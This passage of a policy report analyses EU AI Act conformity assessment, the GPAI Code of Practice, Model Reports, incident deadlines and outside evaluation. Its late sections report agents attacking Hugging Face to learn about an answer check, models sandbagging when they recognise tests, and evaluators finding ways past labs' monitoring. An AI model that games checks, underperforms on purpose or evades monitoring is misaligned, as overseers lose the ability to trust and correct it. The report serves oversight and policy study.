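The standards are very late. Slides published by the Council of the European Union show that the Commission's May 2023 request set a deadline of April 2025, which a new request in 2025 moved to August 2026. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a draft if the consultation on it, called an enquiry, has a positive outcome. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When they skip the vote, they leave the comments from the enquiry for the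 next version, so a standard could come into use with faults that experts have already pointed out.

The first standard to support the Act was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced in July. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October 2026, after the Commission published its decision in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Other important standards are still drafts, including those on risk management (CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, 2026) and cybersecurity (CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*). Both went out for enquiry in May 2026, and the cybersecurity standard is listed for publication in January 2027. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité counts 18 published standards from CEN-CENELEC's committee and 35 under development,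 but some of the published ones cover subjects such as the skills of professional AI ethicists.

EN 18286 covers the provider's organisation, so a company could follow it perfectly and still sell an inaccurate product. For biometric systems, the missing standards also affect who does the assessment. A provider can avoid using a notified body only by applying either harmonised standards for the requirements on the system itself, such as risk management, data and accuracy, or common specifications, which the Commission can adopt as a substitute. EN 18286 covers a separate duty, so if the high-risk rules applied today, following it would not be enough to let a biometric provider assess itself. As more standards become available, providers will need notified bodies less often.

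In November 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the development of these standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her concern is reasonable, because private bodies are deciding much of what the law will require in practice. If a standard sets a weak test for discrimination, every provider that follows it benefits from the presumption. The Act lets an authority act against a system that follows a defective standard and still breaks the rules, but the authority has to prove the breach.

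Providers of general-purpose models could gain the same presumption of conformity from a harmonised standard written for models. EN 18286 is for organisations that provide AI systems, so it does not help A. Until a suitable standard exists, A can rely on the Code of Practice. However, the recitals to the law the EU adopted in July 2026 state that codes of practice do not grant this presumption.

### The case against self-certification, and the defence

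Critics object that providers largely certify themselves. B decides what level of accuracy is appropriate for its tool, tests the tool and judges whether it has passed, and B loses money if the tool fails. The areas left to internal control include decisions about people's jobs, education, credit and asylum claims, and a tool that reads CVs can do as much harm to a rejected applicant as one that reads faces.

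Defenders usually argue that EU product law has worked this way for decades. The 2008 decision from which the Commission took much of the Act's wording offers legislators a range of procedures, from internal control to continuous supervision by a notified body. Makers of ordinary electrical appliances, such as kettles, assess their own products and sign their own declarations. They know the design better than an outsider does, and authorities can order unsafe products off the market. Recital 125 of the Act justifies limiting outside assessment, at least in an initial phase, on the practical ground that existing certifiers have their experience in product safety and the risks from AI are different in nature.

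Outside assessment can also fail. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone while a notified body, TÜV Rheinland, was supervising its quality system. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland*, the Court of Justice recorded in 2017 that TÜV's inspectors had made eight visits in ten years, all announced in advance, and had never checked the firm's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. The Court held that notified bodies had no general duty to do either, although they had to act on signs that a device might not comply. An assessor who reads only what the company has prepared may miss a deliberate fraud, so the right to obtain raw data and run independent tests is more valuable than the certificate.

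The comparison with kettles has limits, though. Someone who gets a shock from a faulty kettle complains, but an applicant whom a hiring tool ranks too low usually sees only a rejection and can't tell whether many similar applicants were ranked too low too. Engineers also agree on how to test a kettle's insulation, while standard methods for testing hiring tools do not yet exist. Finally, self-certification depends on authorities that inspect products after sale, and many member states have been slow to set these up.

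Internal control could work for hiring tools if national authorities regularly picked systems at random, read the files and repeated some of the tests. Without such inspections, the declaration of conformity is just a company's opinion of its own product. Internal control is even harder to defend for a systemic-risk model, because its failures could be rare but very large. An accident would be an unacceptable way to discover that the provider's statements about biological weapons were wrong.

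### What the hiring tool's assessment takes on trust

When B assesses its tool, it can test a good deal without knowing anything about how A built the model. It could take 5,000 real CVs and make two copies of each, identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If 550 of the top 1,000 places went to men's copies and 450 to women's, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. B could also check whether the ranking changes when it rewords the job description, and whether recruiters notice and correct the tool's obvious mistakes.

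These tests cover the whole tool, so B doesn't need to rely on A for the results, but it does for much of the rest of its file. Annex IV requires B to describe any third-party models it used and how it integrated them. B knows its own instructions and database directly, but it will mostly repeat what A has told it about the model's known weaknesses, the filtering of its training data and the security of the servers that run it. B may also be unable to tell whether A's model was trained on the CVs in a public test set, which would make the test results look better than they should.

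The Act's data rules leave an important gap here. Article 10 sets quality criteria for the data used to train, validate and test a high-risk system, but if developing the system does not involve training a model, the criteria apply only to the test data. B has trained nothing, so it could argue that only its test CVs must meet them. On the opposite reading, the criteria also cover A's training data, because the tool relies on a trained model. But B has never seen those data and could hardly show that trillions of tokens are suitable for judging job applicants. The first reading is easier to apply, but it would mean that no conformity assessment examines the data that shaped most of the tool's behaviour.

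Article 25(4), as amended by the Omnibus, should give B some help. It requires A and B to specify in a written agreement the information, technical access and other assistance that B needs to comply. It expressly covers suppliers of AI models, and authorities can now impose fines for breaching it. A must separately give documentation to companies that build on its model. But "technical access" could mean anything from a stable test version to the weights, and a small firm negotiating with a frontier laboratory will probably have to accept the laboratory's standard terms.

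The agreement also needs to cover updates. A substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment. If A replaces the model behind its API with a newer one, B's ranking may change even though B's own code has not, and the earlier test with 10,000 CVs is not reliable evidence about the new version. If A does not announce the change, B might learn of it only from recruiters' complaints. B can protect itself by insisting on a fixed version and repeating its tests before it switches.

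An employer might also skip B and paste CVs into A's ordinary chatbot. Under Article 25, anyone who changes the purpose of an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of its provider. The original provider must then supply documentation and targeted technical access, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A could specify this in its terms of use, and the employer would then have a provider's duties but no right to A's help under Article 25.

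An outside assessor would face a similar problem if B's product handled biometric data instead of CVs. If B built an emotion-recognition product on A's model and applied for a certificate, Annex VII would allow the notified body, as a last resort, to ask for the system's trained models and their relevant parameters. B doesn't have those parameters because it reaches the model only through A's API. The notified body could refuse to certify B's product, which would put commercial pressure on A, but the annex does not clearly oblige A to give access to its model to an assessor hired by another company.

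### The postponement, and the AI Office's new role

None of this is compulsory until the postponed dates of December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as B's and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under Article 111(2), which the Omnibus clarified, if B puts its tool on the market before the December date, the high-risk rules apply only if B later makes significant changes to its design. According to the recitals, later units of the same type are treated as if they were sold on the same date as the first. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but a hiring tool for private employers has no such deadline.

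This gives B a reason to launch early and then describe every change as minor. If the tool is built on a frontier model, B may find it hard to keep doing so, since few firms will want to keep a 2027 model for years. It is not settled whether replacing the model counts as a significant change to the tool's design. It probably should, because the model performs most of the tool's functions.

The Omnibus also rewrote Article 75, on who supervises AI systems built on general-purpose models. The old wording, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* prints alongside the new, gave the AI Office powers to monitor a system if the same provider had developed both the system and its model. The new wording makes the AI Office exclusively competent for such systems, and extends this to cases where two companies in the same group developed them. National authorities keep the following systems:

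- AI related to products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices;
- systems for critical infrastructure;
- certain systems provided by law enforcement authorities, border authorities and financial institutions;
- systems for the administration of justice.

The AI Office also has sole authority over AI systems that are, or are built into, very large online platforms and search engines, which the EU designates under a separate law. This authority covers the companies that provide these systems, but it covers organisations that use them only if they belong to the provider's group. An unrelated employer using A's hiring tool therefore remains under national supervision.

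For these systems, the Omnibus gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority. The Office can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff, and order the company to give access to the system and explain it. It may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act. Since Chapter V is part of the Act, evidence from an investigation of A's chatbot could apparently also support a case about A's model. But the investigation would still have to begin with a legitimate question about the chatbot, and A may keep most of its training records outside the EU.

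If a national authority needs information about A's model to finish investigating an independent company's tool, it can ask the AI Office to obtain that information under Article 75(3).

The new Article 75 makes the Commission responsible for some conformity assessments, but notified bodies carry them out. Paragraph 1e makes the Commission's AI Office responsible for assessing and testing, before sale, high-risk systems under its supervision that need an outside assessor. The text adopted by the European Union requires the Commission to entrust this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if a notified body performs it badly. The provider applies to the Commission and pays the notified body directly.

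Very few products will need such an assessment. National authorities generally remain responsible for AI in regulated products, and most other high-risk systems use internal control, so the rule mainly concerns biometric systems that a model provider builds on its own model. Suppose A adapts its frontier model into a voice assistant that infers whether callers are angry, and has not fully applied the relevant standards. A notified body would assess the assistant for the Commission and could, after exhausting other means, demand access to the trained model and its relevant parameters, which A would have because the model is its own. But the notified body could ask only for what it needed to judge the assistant against the high-risk requirements, and A could already be selling the underlying model to other customers.

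## What the provider must do and document

The supervisor has no certificate to rely on, so must start with what company A has written about its model. The Code of Practice turns the brief duties in Articles 53 and 55 into specific steps, documents and deadlines.

### Duties for every general-purpose model

Under Article 53, a provider must keep a technical file for the authorities, inform the companies that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

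Annex XI of the Act, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, requires the technical file to cover at least the model's architecture and number of parameters, its main design choices, the origin and selection of its training data, and the compute, time and energy used for training. A supervisor can check some of these figures against each other. If A reported 400 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens but only 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the supervisor could tell from the 6 × N × D formula that something was wrong or missing. But figures that agree may still be false, and A has to hand over the file only when an authority asks for it.

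Company B, which builds the hiring tool, gets a shorter list of information. Under the European Commission's *Annex XII*, A must tell B what the model is for, which uses A forbids, how the model connects to other software, how long its inputs can be, and where the training data came from. The list does not mention test results. Article 53 also requires, in general terms, that the information give B a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. B would have to rely on that clause, or on its contract, to learn how the model performed in A's tests.

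EU law lets companies copy works for text and data mining unless the copyright owner has opted out, and A must have a copyright policy for detecting and respecting these opt-outs when it collects training data. The policy can't show whether A's web crawler stayed away from a newspaper that had opted out, so a supervisor would need the crawler's logs to check.

Only the training-content summary has to be public. Providers must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content*. Authors and publishers can compare the summary with what they know of their own works, but they can't see what the provider left out.

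### What Article 55 adds

In Osborne Clarke's copy of the current text, Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four more duties:

- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay;
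- protect the model and the hardware that holds it against cyberattack.

The article specifies no test, score or number of days. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) supplies much of that detail in ten commitments. The chapter applies only to systemic-risk models, and only companies that sign it take on its commitments.

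### The safety framework

A signatory first writes a safety framework, a company-wide document on how it will assess and reduce systemic risks. The framework must define levels of danger, called risk tiers, and describe the safeguards the company would need at each one. It must also include an estimate of when the company will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. During training, staff run quick tests at "trigger points" the company has chosen, such as a certain amount of compute.

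Suppose A settles its plan for the 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP training run on 1 March 2027 and intends to release the model on 1 October. It must notify the Commission by 15 March. If it notifies the Commission that day, it must approve its framework by 12 April and give the AI Office an unredacted copy by 19 April. The AI Office then has more than five months to question A's rules for judging the model before customers can use it. This timing is an advantage because A may find it much harder to change a threshold once it has the test results and a release date.

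A must review the framework at least every twelve months after release, and sooner if, for example, a serious incident casts doubt on it. In the review, A must record any cases where it did not follow the framework. The Code commits A to sending the AI Office the updated framework but not the review, so the Office would probably have to ask for the record of those cases.

The framework must also show who is responsible for overseeing risks, managing them, monitoring that work and checking that it is adequate. A provider can satisfy the Code by giving the monitoring role to an executive who does not also run research or product development. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) offers a checklist for this commitment because the division of roles most needed clarification. A supervisor can see from an organisation chart that A has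 separated the jobs, but not whether the monitoring executive has ever managed to delay a release.

### From named risks to test results

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- *Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm*: the model makes an attack or accident much easier or much worse.
- *Loss of control*: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- *Cyber offence*: the model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on power grids.
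- *Harmful manipulation*: the model helps someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

A must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then does risk modelling, which means writing scenarios for each risk it has identified and working out how the model could lead to harm. For a biological attack, A might ask who would attempt one, which steps they usually fail at, and which of those steps the model could help with.

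A next has to estimate the probability and severity of the harm, which the Code lets it express in words or numbers. If 100 people a year attempt an attack and the model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, the expected number of successful attacks rises from 0.001 to 0.003 a year. A could report that its model triples the risk, or that a successful attack remains "very unlikely", and both would be true. A supervisor should therefore ask for the numbers on which a verbal score is based if A has them, and for A's reasoning if it doesn't.

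The evaluations test whether the model can do what the scenarios assume. The Code requires methods that are at least state of the art, and results that are accurate in the test setting, informative about the world outside it, and reproducible. Testers must try to draw out the model's full ability (elicitation), with at least as much skill as the attackers in the scenario. They must also reduce the chance that the model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for designing, running and analysing the tests for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must also test the model unless an exception applies.

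A careful reader can sometimes identify a weak test from the report alone. In the experiment with A's model, forty people used the model and forty others had only a search engine. If 20% of such people would succeed without the model and 40% would succeed with it, an experiment of this size would have only about a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take about eighty people in each group. A's statement that the first group "did no better" could therefore be honest even if the model doubles the success rate, because the experiment was too small to detect a doubling reliably.

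The Code also has a shorter route for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and A must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. If the model qualifies for a given risk, A does not need outside evaluators for that risk. This is reasonable for a small variant of a model that A has examined thoroughly. But a model released before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference even if it never went through the Code's assessment. A only needs to have enough information about it and no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

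### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

For each of the four named risks, the provider must define measurable risk tiers based at least partly on the model's capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and add a safety margin for problems such as tests that miss some of the model's capabilities or safeguards that users learn to bypass. The provider may continue developing, selling or using the model only if it finds the risks acceptable by these criteria.

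Two companies could therefore each follow their own framework fully and still reach opposite conclusions from the same result. Suppose a model raises the share of novices who complete a dangerous planning task from 20% to 32%. A company whose tier starts at a doubling of the success rate would find that the model is below it, but a company whose tier starts at an increase of ten percentage points would find that the model has reached it and needs stronger safeguards.

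In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that this leaves the AI Office enforcing definitions it has little power over. Providers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing, and she objects that nobody makes them disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without prescribing them. Her criticism is too strong for signatories of the Code, who must justify their acceptance criteria to the AI Office and keep a record of their key decisions. But she is right that the criteria are hard to compare, and the public sees much less of the reasoning than the AI Office does.

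The AI Office can challenge a tier because the Code requires criteria to be "appropriate" and defines that word in terms of the purpose of assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Office also receives the unredacted frameworks of every signatory with a systemic-risk model, so it can ask why A tolerates twice as much help to novices as its competitors do. This comparison would not expose a lenient tier if every company chose a similar one.

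### What OpenAI's public framework shows

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) compared company policies with the Code and listed published frameworks for five of eight developers. OpenAI's was version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, three months before the Code appeared.

That version tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the "High" level in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards before it releases such a model. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, for example by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, the company also needs safeguards during development. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's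 leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the process.

OpenAI's conclusion here depends mostly on the word "meaningful", and the framework attaches no test score to it. Since the Code requires measurable tiers, a supervisor could ask which result would have led OpenAI to the opposite conclusion. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High-level system without comparable safeguards. As a signatory of the Code, however, OpenAI must judge whether the risks from its own model are acceptable. A competitor's carelessness doesn't make those risks acceptable, though OpenAI can argue that its model then adds little to the danger.

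This public version has no tier for harmful manipulation, one of the Code's four named risks, and no estimate of when OpenAI expects to reach the next level. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote an example framework for a hypothetical developer based on the Code. It has a section on such estimates and another on risk reports for models used inside the company. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller document. At the end of July 2026, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that the company had described how its practices align with the Code.

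Under the Code, a company has to publish only summaries of its framework and Model Reports, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. It may remove anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary of a Model Report must describe the results and safeguards at a high level, but it can omit the test transcripts, the detailed security measures and the company's plans for the next six months. There is good reason to keep some of this secret, since a published list of the questions that a model's filters miss would help attackers more than the public. But these omissions leave independent researchers with little evidence for checking the company's conclusion.

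### Safeguards and the theft of weights

If A finds a risk unacceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before it continues. It can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse certain requests, filter the model's inputs and outputs, or limit access to vetted customers. The safeguards must withstand people who try to defeat them, and which safeguards are sufficient depends on how A releases the model. For example, a filter on A's servers doesn't help if users can download the weights and run the model on their own computers.

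A thief who copies the weights can also avoid the filter, so the Code requires protection against theft. A must set a "security goal" that specifies which attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and outside criminals who have roughly ten experienced professionals, several months and up to one million euros. The Code doesn't name foreign intelligence services in this minimum. A must also cover any other attackers it expects, but A decides who those are. A supervisor should scrutinize this choice closely if the model could be valuable to a government.

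The Code lists security measures that A must take or replace with equivalents. They include a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption, strict limits on who can enter the data centre, background checks on staff, and isolated environments that prevent a model from copying itself out. The security commitment does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download, and it ends when A publishes the weights, because in either case theft would add little to the danger.

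### The Model Report

A brings all this together in its Model Report, where it must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report describes the model, how A trained it, how people use it, and how A wants it to behave. It includes all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, with the methods and scoring, and compares the risk when safeguards are in place with the model's fully elicited abilities. A must attach any available reports from outside evaluators and security reviewers, as far as confidentiality allows.

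The provider also has to supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five are enough to show what a test looked like, but not to check its result. If 2% of the transcripts contained a dangerous answer, a random sample of five would miss all of them about 90% of the time. A sample of 300 would miss them all only about 0.2% of the time. The Code lets the AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of samples, and it should do so for any important test.

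The table lists statements that A might make in its report and how far the AI Office could confirm each one from the report and its attachments.

| Statement in A's Model Report | Can the AI Office confirm it from the document alone? |
|---|---|
| The report assesses all four named risks | Yes |
| A has told the model to refuse requests for help with weapons | Partly: the report must list the topics and supply the system prompt (the standing instructions), but the model may not obey |
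| The test score is below the tier in A's framework | Partly: the Office can compare the two numbers but cannot confirm the score |
| The experiment was large enough to detect serious help | Mostly, by calculation, if A reports the group sizes and baseline correctly |
| Volunteers with the model did no better than the others | No: this needs the full transcripts and scoring sheets |
| A selected the sample transcripts at random | No: this needs the complete set and the selection method |
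| An outside evaluator tested the model | Partly: the evaluator's report may be attached, and the Office can contact its authors |
| A has encrypted the weights and registered every copy | No: this needs an inspection or technical evidence |
| The model gives no serious help with making a pathogen | No |

The Office can most easily confirm that the report is complete and consistent. It can also reject an argument whose conclusion does not follow from A's own figures, without running its own tests. To check nearly everything else, it needs access to records, people or the model itself.

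### Timing, and what the AI Office does next

The AI Office must have access to the Model Report by the time A places the model on the market, so it may receive the report on the morning of the release. The Code does not require A to wait for the Office's response.

A can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the Office considers that it is acting in good faith, so the report for a model released on 1 October 2027 could arrive on 22 October. A must still provide an interim report that gives its reasons for going ahead and any important changes in the wider risk landscape, but it can leave out the detailed evaluation results. For three weeks, the Office could have A's conclusion without the detailed results behind it, while the public is already using the model. If the model's weights are downloadable, the full report would come far too late, because people could already have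 copied them.

After release, A must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its argument, such as an incident, a new tool that makes the model more capable, or a better test. If A deliberately changes the model in a way that requires an update, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the changed version. A must also send an updated report every six months for each of its most capable models, unless the model's abilities and behaviour have not changed, the model is similarly safe to an earlier one, or A will release a more capable model within a month.

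The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* explains that the AI Office will normally raise doubts about a Model Report in a technical compliance dialogue, and can use its formal powers if this isn't enough. The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Dialogue is a sensible way to deal with an ambiguous result or a missing appendix, but neither the Act nor the Code sets a deadline for the Office to read a Model Report or give the provider its view.

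### Deadlines for serious incidents

If a provider knows or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to serious harm, the Code requires it to submit a first report by a deadline that depends on the kind of harm. The period starts when the provider becomes aware of the model's involvement.

| What happened | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
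| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the provider has done in response. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks. The final report, with an analysis of the causes, is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

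The reporting deadline starts sooner for a company that looks carefully for incidents than for one that doesn't. Suppose a criminal uses A's model to break into a hospital's computers. The hospital may not know which model the criminal used. A could find out from its logs, but only if it keeps and examines them. The Code commits signatories to search for such information in media reports, research and incident databases as well as in their own monitoring. A supervisor who receives no reports therefore needs to know how thoroughly the company searched.

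The Code also covers the theft of model weights, which the Act may not. The Act's definition of a serious incident refers to AI systems and to harms such as death, property damage and disruption of infrastructure, but does not mention stolen weights. A company that has not signed the Code might argue that it need not report a theft until somebody uses the stolen model to cause harm, by which time a warning would be of little use.

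### Signing the Code, or refusing

The duties in Articles 53 and 55 apply whether or not a company signs the Code. The Commission and the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. According to the Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that use other methods. They also belong to a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, on how to apply the Code consistently.

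Even so, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. In its early guidance, the European Commission said that the AI Office may consider adherence when it monitors a provider, and may count the provider's commitments under the Code in its favour when setting a fine.

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the current official text, requires a company that doesn't sign the Code to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance". Article 55 has the same rule for systemic-risk models. The company could in principle use better methods than the Code's. But the Code's dates for sending frameworks and Model Reports to the AI Office would not apply to it, and the technical file under Article 53 is due only on request. The AI Office may therefore have to ask for documents that signatories send automatically, and must first work out whether an unfamiliar method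 is as good as the one in the Code.

In September 2026 the Commission's list had 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the documentation and copyright duties. Most of the leading Western laboratories have therefore promised to write Model Reports. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list. Because Meta has not signed, the AI Office cannot compare Meta's acceptance criteria with those of other companies unless Meta provides them voluntarily or the Office requests them.

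### Standards for models

A harmonised standard for models would replace the Code and, unlike the Code, give a presumption of conformity. However, the standards the Commission requested in 2023 and 2025 were for high-risk AI systems, so the current European programme does not replace the Code.

MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* reports that Google DeepMind and Anthropic are among the leading companies pushing for industry-led safety standards and more coordination on the pace of frontier development. The article appeared as governments were scrutinizing recent AI hacking incidents. These companies' engineers know more than almost anyone about how to elicit a model's abilities or secure its weights. A common standard could also make results comparable, for example by fixing how many volunteers an experiment needs and how testers score the volunteers'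 answers.

The case for industry leadership is much weaker for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Under the Code, the AI Office can reject A's threshold as inappropriate without first rebutting a presumption that A has complied. If A and its competitors wrote the same threshold into a harmonised standard, the AI Office would have to presume that any company meeting it had complied with the law. Developers could reasonably lead on test methods, but public authorities should set the limits on risk, because the people who would bear most of the harm are not represented in the companies' meetings.

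## Outside evaluators hired by the provider

Tests by outside evaluators could confirm results that the supervisor must otherwise take on trust from the provider's Model Report. The Act does not clearly require such tests, because recital 114 allows "internal or independent external testing". The Code sets a firmer requirement, but Meta has not signed it and could argue that tests by its own staff are enough.

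interface, a European think tank on technology policy, wrote during the drafting that mandatory outside assessment before release was arguably the most contentious measure in the Code. It defended the measure against growing opposition from industry. The duty survived, with two exceptions.

### What the Code requires

Appendix 3.5 of the Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* requires a signatory to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test its model for each systemic risk, in addition to running its own tests. The results form part of the assessment that the signatory must finish before releasing the model.

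One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier reference model. The other applies if A fails to appoint a qualified evaluator "despite early search efforts", for example a public call open for 20 business days. A must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. In its Model Report, A must justify using an exception or, if evaluators took part, explain why it chose them.

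The second exception is easy to abuse because the provider writes the call for evaluators. Few good evaluators would apply if the provider gave them two weeks, allowed access only through the public API and banned them from publishing. Qualified evaluators are also scarce, so a failed search would not look suspicious. The AI Office should therefore ask for the text of the call, the applications and the provider's reasons for rejecting them.

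Evaluators must have expertise in the particular risk and experience in testing models. They also need adequate information security and must agree to protect confidential information. These qualifications don't include any rule on shareholdings, fees or other work for the provider, so any limits on those ties have to come from the word "independent".

As the Future of Life Institute (2025) summarises the Code, adequate access can include:

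- *activations*, the values that the model calculates internally as it processes an input;
- *gradients*, which show how a small change to each parameter would affect the result;
- *logits*, the scores the model gives to each possible next token;
- *chains of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.

Evaluators' access can also include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A tester who gets only refusals learns little about what the model could do for someone who gets past them. Evaluators should also receive relevant information, such as earlier test results, and enough time, for which the Code's benchmark is 20 business days. The provider may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without permission, because it could otherwise train the model to pass those particular tests.

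But the Code requires the more intrusive forms of access only "as appropriate", and does not specify which risks require them. A provider could offer ordinary API access and describe it as adequate, and the AI Office would have to show why it wasn't.

The Code also requires A to give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable released model and to a version with minimal safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe. A may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing if they follow certain rules, and it can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days. The Code gives no comparable protection to evaluators who test the model before release, so their right to publish depends on their contract with A.

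### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examines Anthropic's conclusion that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developer did not intend.

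Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its conclusion on eight claims. Three concern the models themselves: they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the expected harm from their known misalignment is low, and they are very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment that affects their behaviour generally. Another is that Anthropic's safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model turned out to be misaligned in known ways or only in particular situations. These safeguards include monitoring that reviews the models' activity afterwards and "sandboxes" that restrict what the models can reach.

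METR saw the internal version of the report, including examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. It based its review solely on that document and called the review "relatively lightweight". METR did not run its own tests on the models for the review, so it would probably not count as an external evaluation under the Code. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented, but did not change its conclusions.

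METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk. It based this mainly on the models' still-limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This reassurance weakens with each more capable model, even if the safeguards stay the same.

METR also judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A hypothetical example shows why the second criticism is serious. Suppose one model in ten is dangerously misaligned and a set of tests clears 95% of the safe models. If the tests also clear 60% of the misaligned ones, a model that passes still has a 6.6% chance of being misaligned. If they clear only 5% of the misaligned ones, the chance falls to 0.6%. A supervisor who knows only that the model passed can't tell which case applies.

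Adding more tests would help less if they all fail for the same reason. Anthropic's list of limitations includes the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than it believes. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test could pass many different tests without being safe.

The unpublished examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report would therefore have been too optimistic about this safeguard, even if every sentence in the report was true. The AI Office should ask for the same unpublished examples and should not treat the public version of a risk report as a fair sample of the evidence.

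METR had other reasons to look closely at monitoring, because its staff had tested such systems directly and found evidence that a document review could not have supplied. According to METR's *Updates*, one of its staff spent three weeks in early 2026 trying to defeat part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and an employee of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported similar results after three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring.

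### Six days at OpenAI

METR had more direct access when it investigated the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. According to MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and METR's Ajeya Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They had agreed with OpenAI in advance on seven questions to answer, and they analysed about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. They took no payment. OpenAI could redact their report, but they said it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

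The investigators found that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to learn about a check on their answers that OpenAI never ran. An outsider with access only to the finished model could hardly have discovered this, because the evidence was in records of the agents' actions and their messages to one another.

If all three investigators had worked eight hours on each of the six days, they would have had under seven minutes per transcript, so they could not have read long ones closely without automated help. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the report describes its methods but omits the prompts used in the analysis. Another team would therefore struggle to repeat the work exactly, even if OpenAI gave it the same transcripts.

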